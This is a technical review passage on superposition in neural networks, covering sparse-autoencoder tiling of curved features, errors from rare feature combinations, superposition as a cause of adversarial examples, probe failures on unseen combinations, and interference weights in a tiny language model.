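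Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of the features. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, and the higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But when the length of the feature also varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They consider varying lengths more realistic, and the weekday circles do vary in size.

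The value of α is also uncertain. In two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, firing rates fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and Michaud and colleagues infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. In their notation, though, the exponent is 1 + α, so these measurements make α negative, which would be harmless. The earlier exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 for TopK SAEs give an α between 0 and 0.2, with values on either side of the measured β. Tiling also changes the firing rates, so latents can't give a clean estimate of α.

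Direct checks found little sign of runaway tiling. Very fine tiles should have almost identical directions, but in the Gemma SAEs only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, those neighbours never fired. The stable ranges in Haiku are also evidence against runaway tiling.

Moderate tiling seems to occur. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B represented curved features with groups of latents that each covered a small region, instead of a few latents that spanned the whole subspace. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes SAEs whose sparsity is measured in active blocks instead of active latents, so that a whole multidimensional feature counts as no more than one active block.

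### Are such features rare?

The best evidence that multidimensional features are rare comes from Engels and colleagues, who inspected about 500 groups of latents in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral and found clear cases only for weekdays, months and years. Most concepts also have no obvious order or cycle, so there is less reason to expect a curved representation for "poodle" than for a date.

The search could easily have missed other multidimensional features. The automatic tests covered only two-dimensional planes, so a curve that needs six dimensions might not stand out. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups or used too weak a clustering method. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem with Haiku. They found dozens of latents vaguely related to line breaks but couldn't tell them apart until they tested the latents on artificial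 text.

Once researchers knew what to look for, they found curves for token length, character count, line width and characters remaining, all within one task. Others have found curves for colours and dates. One ordinary task uses four such features, so they are probably common in tasks that involve quantities or positions, though they may be a small share of all features.

A moderate number of curves would have little effect on estimates of m. Suppose 10,000 of an SAE's 100,000 latents belong to families of ten that each tile one curve. The true number of features is then 91,000, and Vompa's width for 20 active features changes by only about 15 dimensions. The families affect the other assumptions more, because neighbouring tiles occur together, distant tiles exclude each other, and the tiles' directions follow their order along the curve.

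## Errors from features that rarely occur together

A training loss is an average over the training data, so an error that occurs only when two particular features are active together has little effect on it if that rarely happens. Suppose a million independent features each fire on 1 input in 50,000, so that 20 are active on average. Two given features are then both active on only 1 input in 2.5 billion. But 20 active features form 190 pairs, so a typical input contains many pairs that are each this rare.

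### How little a rare pair affects the loss

Suppose two of these features share a dimension and point in opposite directions. ReLU read-outs miss both features whenever they occur together. Giving each its own dimension would lower the average squared error by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Using the extra dimension for a feature the layer doesn't currently represent would lower the error by 2 × 10⁻⁵, 25,000 times as much. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the layer to separate the pair.

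Most combinations of three or more features never appear in the training data. In ten trillion inputs, a given pair should occur about 4,000 times on average, but a given set of three only 0.08 times. More than nine-tenths of all sets of three would never occur, even though an input with 20 active features contains 1,140 sets of three.

The layer still reads most new combinations correctly, because most overlaps are small and partly cancel. Vompa's formula gives a width of 3,060 dimensions for a typical input. With random directions at that width, a normal approximation predicts a false alarm on about 3 inputs in 10,000. But there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of 20 active features, so roughly 10⁹⁸ of them cause a false alarm.

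An adversary can look for a set of features that, when active together, make an inactive feature appear active. For a typical inactive feature, activating the seven features that overlap with it most would raise its read-out to about 0.57, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5.

A change in the data can have the same effect by accident. If the two features with opposite directions occur together on 1% of inputs in a new collection of texts, the error becomes 25 million times as frequent, even though the network is the same.

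### Is "Christmas in July" harder than a random pair?

Vompa's example of an unusual combination is "Christmas in July", which a network may have to recognise without the words that usually accompany Christmas. If feature directions were random, this pair would be no harder to read than any other.

Correlations between features make unusual combinations harder to represent accurately, because training fits the feature directions to the combinations in the data. If two features never occur together in the data, their directions can have a large negative overlap with little increase in training loss. The combinations missing from the data can therefore be the ones with the most harmful overlaps.

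Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found this pattern in a small network. They used two sets of 100 features and activated two features at a time, always from the same set. The overlaps between features from different sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Because they chose which features could occur together, this is causal evidence, but only for a toy network. They describe the note as very preliminary.

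"Christmas in July" also lacks the features that normally raise the read-out for "Christmas". In the Wikipedia network of Prieto and colleagues, that read-out was only 0.2 without other words. Suppose that related words add 0.6 in an ordinary Christmas text, bringing it to 0.8, and that "July" subtracts 0.1. The read-out for "Christmas in July" would then be 0.1. A December text with all the related words but not "Christmas" would have a read-out of 0.6, so no threshold could classify all three texts correctly.

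A network could solve the problem for "Christmas in July" by learning a separate feature for it, since it is a familiar phrase, but a layer can't have a separate feature for each of 500 billion pairs. Correlations can therefore make common combinations easier to store but exceptions harder to read. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect in a language model.

### Attacks on toy networks

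An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Superposition is one possible explanation. If the directions of many features overlap with the direction of a target feature, small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the target's read-out.

If m feature directions of length 1 are evenly spread in d dimensions, the squared overlaps of a target feature with all m features, including itself, add up to m/d. For a given length, the most harmful input change alters each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. If the bias and the ReLU are ignored, the squared error in the target's read-out is then m/d times what it would be without superposition.

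Elhage and colleagues measured how vulnerable their storage networks were to adversarial input changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As features became sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled and closely followed the number of features per dimension. This is causal evidence about sparsity in toy networks, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of superposition, because making features sparser also changes the test inputs.

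In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the test with stronger attacks. They trained 30 networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, with features active on 10% to 100% of inputs. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. They expected sparser inputs by themselves to lower vulnerability, because an attacker can influence fewer read-outs when fewer features are active.

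They then trained the networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension, and the average overlap between features was about half as large. Adversarial training therefore reduces superposition in these networks. But the networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as their total.

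Reducing superposition in this way can be difficult. In an earlier trial, Elhage and colleagues needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to eliminate it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a classification task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (first titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to pick the class with the most evidence. Its middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes.

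To make such a network answer B instead of A, the best attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_B − w_A. If all directions were perpendicular, only the evidence for A and B would change. The attacks that Stevinson and colleagues found by optimisation had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. This agreement is expected, because the main version of the network is linear and the optimisation follows its gradient.

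Their interventions are more informative:

- When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.
- When they kept the width fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell.
- When they forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all others, attacks between the other classes left its evidence unchanged.

Superposition therefore causes vulnerability in this task, but the task has hardly any other source of vulnerability. With enough dimensions, the network can compute the correct answer exactly, and an attack can then change its answer only by also changing the correct answer. The experiment can't show how much superposition matters when other weaknesses are present.

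The same toy networks suggest why an attack on one network often works on another. When features were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in correlated pairs, the two features in each pair became perpendicular, and 33% of attacks transferred. When the correlations followed a cycle through all the classes, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. Correlations in real data could similarly give different networks the same weaknesses.

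### Do overlaps explain attacks on image classifiers?

Stevinson and colleagues also trained small vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer before the final class scores. They measured how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with the overlaps between the classes' directions. For ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. For 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

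A network without an inserted narrow layer showed a similar pattern. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the activations' variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These experiments show that narrowing the representation changes the side effects of an attack, but not that it makes the attack easier. If ten class scores all depend on two numbers, moving the activations towards one class must also change the other scores according to their overlaps with that class. The two-dimensional classifier was also much less accurate on ordinary images, at 59% compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one.

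Gorton and Lewis compared a normally trained ResNet18, a standard but fairly small image classifier, with versions adversarially trained at different strengths. With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis treat lower SAE error as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis that would explain the improvement.

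But adversarial training might also concentrate the variance of the activations in fewer directions, which would make the activations easier to reconstruct even if features overlapped as much as before. The comparison is causal evidence that adversarial training changes SAE error, but only indirect evidence about superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they couldn't test whether reducing it makes the classifier more robust.

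Across 100,000 images per condition, the average number of active SAE latents in the last stage of ResNet18 rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a strong multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a weaker one-step attack. If the additional latents are real features with random directions and similar values, the strong attack increases interference by about two-thirds. However, this evidence is correlational, and an SAE trained on normal images may produce spurious latents when activations are unusual.

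### Rival explanations of adversarial examples

Ilyas and others proposed a rival explanation in 2019, in which networks rely on patterns that help predict the correct class but change when the image is altered slightly. A dog photograph might contain a faint texture that is more common in cat photographs, and strengthening it could make the network classify the dog as a cat. The network would make this mistake even if every feature had its own dimension.

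The main evidence comes from deliberately mislabelled images. Researchers attacked images to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer, then trained a new network on the attacked images with that answer as the label. The new network learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the attacks must have added patterns that help to identify the class. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could also explain this result, because an attack may activate combinations of useful circuits that interfere with each other.

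High-dimensional geometry provides another explanation. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If a read-out gives them weights of equal size, small changes that all push it in the same direction have almost 400 times the effect of random changes of the same size. Worst-case interference adds up in the same way, but this effect can occur with a single feature and no overlapping directions.

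A related geometric argument shows that rare errors can be close to almost every input. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of the surface of a sphere in 150,000 dimensions. A typical point on the sphere is then at most about 0.8% of the radius away from an error. Real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so this number doesn't apply to them directly.

Several experiments could help to separate these explanations:

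| Experiment | If overlaps are the main cause | If fragile clues are the main cause | If high dimension is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce feature overlaps while the network keeps using the same clues | Attacks need much larger changes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Train networks to use the same clues with different feature arrangements | Few attacks transfer | Many attacks transfer | Depends on how similar their decision boundaries are |
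| Use fewer pixels but keep the same clues and feature overlaps | Little effect | Little effect | Attacks need larger changes relative to the image |

The first would be the most direct, but it requires a way to change overlaps in a trained network without changing anything else. The explanations could also all be partly correct. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change. Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause. The toy experiments support superposition as a possible cause, but the image experiments don't establish how much of the vulnerability it explains.

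### Familiar features in new combinations

The tools that researchers use to read features can also fail when the data changes. These tools include linear probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested probes and SAEs on synthetic activations with known features.

An example with three features in two dimensions illustrates the problem. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3. A probe has to detect whether feature 1 is above 0.5. It can't isolate feature 1 in two dimensions, as it could in three, but it can use the fact that feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in the training data. This shortcut fails when feature 1 occurs with feature 3.

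The larger tests used 50 to 10,000 features and again withheld certain combinations from training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared several ways to recover the features:

- **Sparse search with the true directions.** A compressed-sensing algorithm recovered the features of each input. A classifier trained on them was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations at every size.
- **Sparse search with learned directions.** With up to 500 features, accuracy on the new combinations was about 92%. With 10,000 features, the recovered values had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true ones.
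- **Linear probes.** These reached about 83% in the range where sparse search with learned directions reached 92%.
- **SAEs.** Classifiers that used SAE latents had no consistent advantage over probes trained directly on the activations.

The success with the true directions shows that the activations still contained the necessary information. To find out why SAEs missed it, the researchers kept each SAE's learned directions but replaced its encoder with the sparse search. This barely helped, so the main problem was that the learned directions were wrong.

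That result counts against Vompa's suggestion that SAEs fail on new combinations of features because their encoders are nearly linear. A linear encoder can still cause errors, but a better encoder can't make up for wrong directions. More data didn't solve the problem for SAEs either. In a test with 10 of 100 features active, the correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 for sparse search with learned directions once it had 1,000 training examples, but stayed lower for the SAEs.

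These synthetic layers are very crowded. The 100 features in that test share 47 dimensions, which is about the minimum for sparse search to work. Vompa's formula gives about 790 dimensions for linear read-outs with an error below 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01. Linear probes would probably handle new combinations more easily in a less crowded layer.

The researchers controlled which combinations appeared in training, so the experiment is causal, but its data is synthetic. They also tested their methods on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse search with learned directions, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs. The test texts came from the same kinds of data as the training texts, so these results don't measure performance on new combinations.

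Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. One could train a probe for "Christmas" on texts that don't mention summer months and test it on texts about Christmas in July. If the probe fails but the language model still answers questions about Christmas correctly, the problem is in the probe. If both fail, that is better evidence that the model's own read-outs depend on the usual combinations.

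### Connections that help and connections that are noise

Overlapping features also create unwanted connections between layers. Suppose each of two layers has a million features, and a space with 3,060 dimensions connects them. The first layer's features then have a trillion possible connections to the second layer's. But the first layer's directions and the second layer's read-out vectors contain only about 6 billion numbers, so training can't set every connection independently.

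Olah and colleagues call the unwanted connections interference weights and consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between a connection's actual strength and the ideal strength it could have in an imagined larger network. Under the second, a connection is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

One study compared pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random seeds. In the simplest setup, the useful connections were positive in both networks, while the strengths of the interference weights were unrelated. In a more complex setup, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference weights were often as strong as useful connections, so a connection's strength doesn't reliably show whether it matters.

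In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to describe part of its computation in terms of features. They then calculated the roughly 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores.

For example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because other parts of the network give "utions" low scores. Training put little pressure on the model to remove the unwanted connection, since it hardly changes the prediction.

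Turner and colleagues measured the effect of each connection on the model's output probabilities, and estimated from a random sample how many connections help:

- About 47.6% of the sampled connections improved the predictions on average, and 12.7% had no effect. The remaining 40% or so made predictions worse on average, though many of these effects were tiny.
- Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01. For comparison, the model's training loss was about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07.
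- The most influential connections nearly always helped. Within each type of connection, the most influential helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections left after this filtering provide 90% of the total benefit. But that is still about 8 million connections, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model.

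These are causal measurements of individual connections in a real but tiny language model. That superposition created the harmful ones is inferred. This is plausible for "IN" and "utions", because the connection wouldn't help a model that could set it independently. For the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence is only correlational. Anthropic's researchers found that many connections went unused over millions of tokens because the features at their two ends were never active together. This is expected of interference, but the researchers didn't test whether removing these connections affects the model.

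Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. The measurements in the tiny model don't test it because they average over ordinary text. They also can't easily distinguish noise from a connection that the model needs only in rare cases. Removing the least influential 70% of connections and then testing the model on unusual texts would help distinguish them. If most of these connections are noise, the model should do at least as well as before, but if many handle rare combinations, it should do worse.
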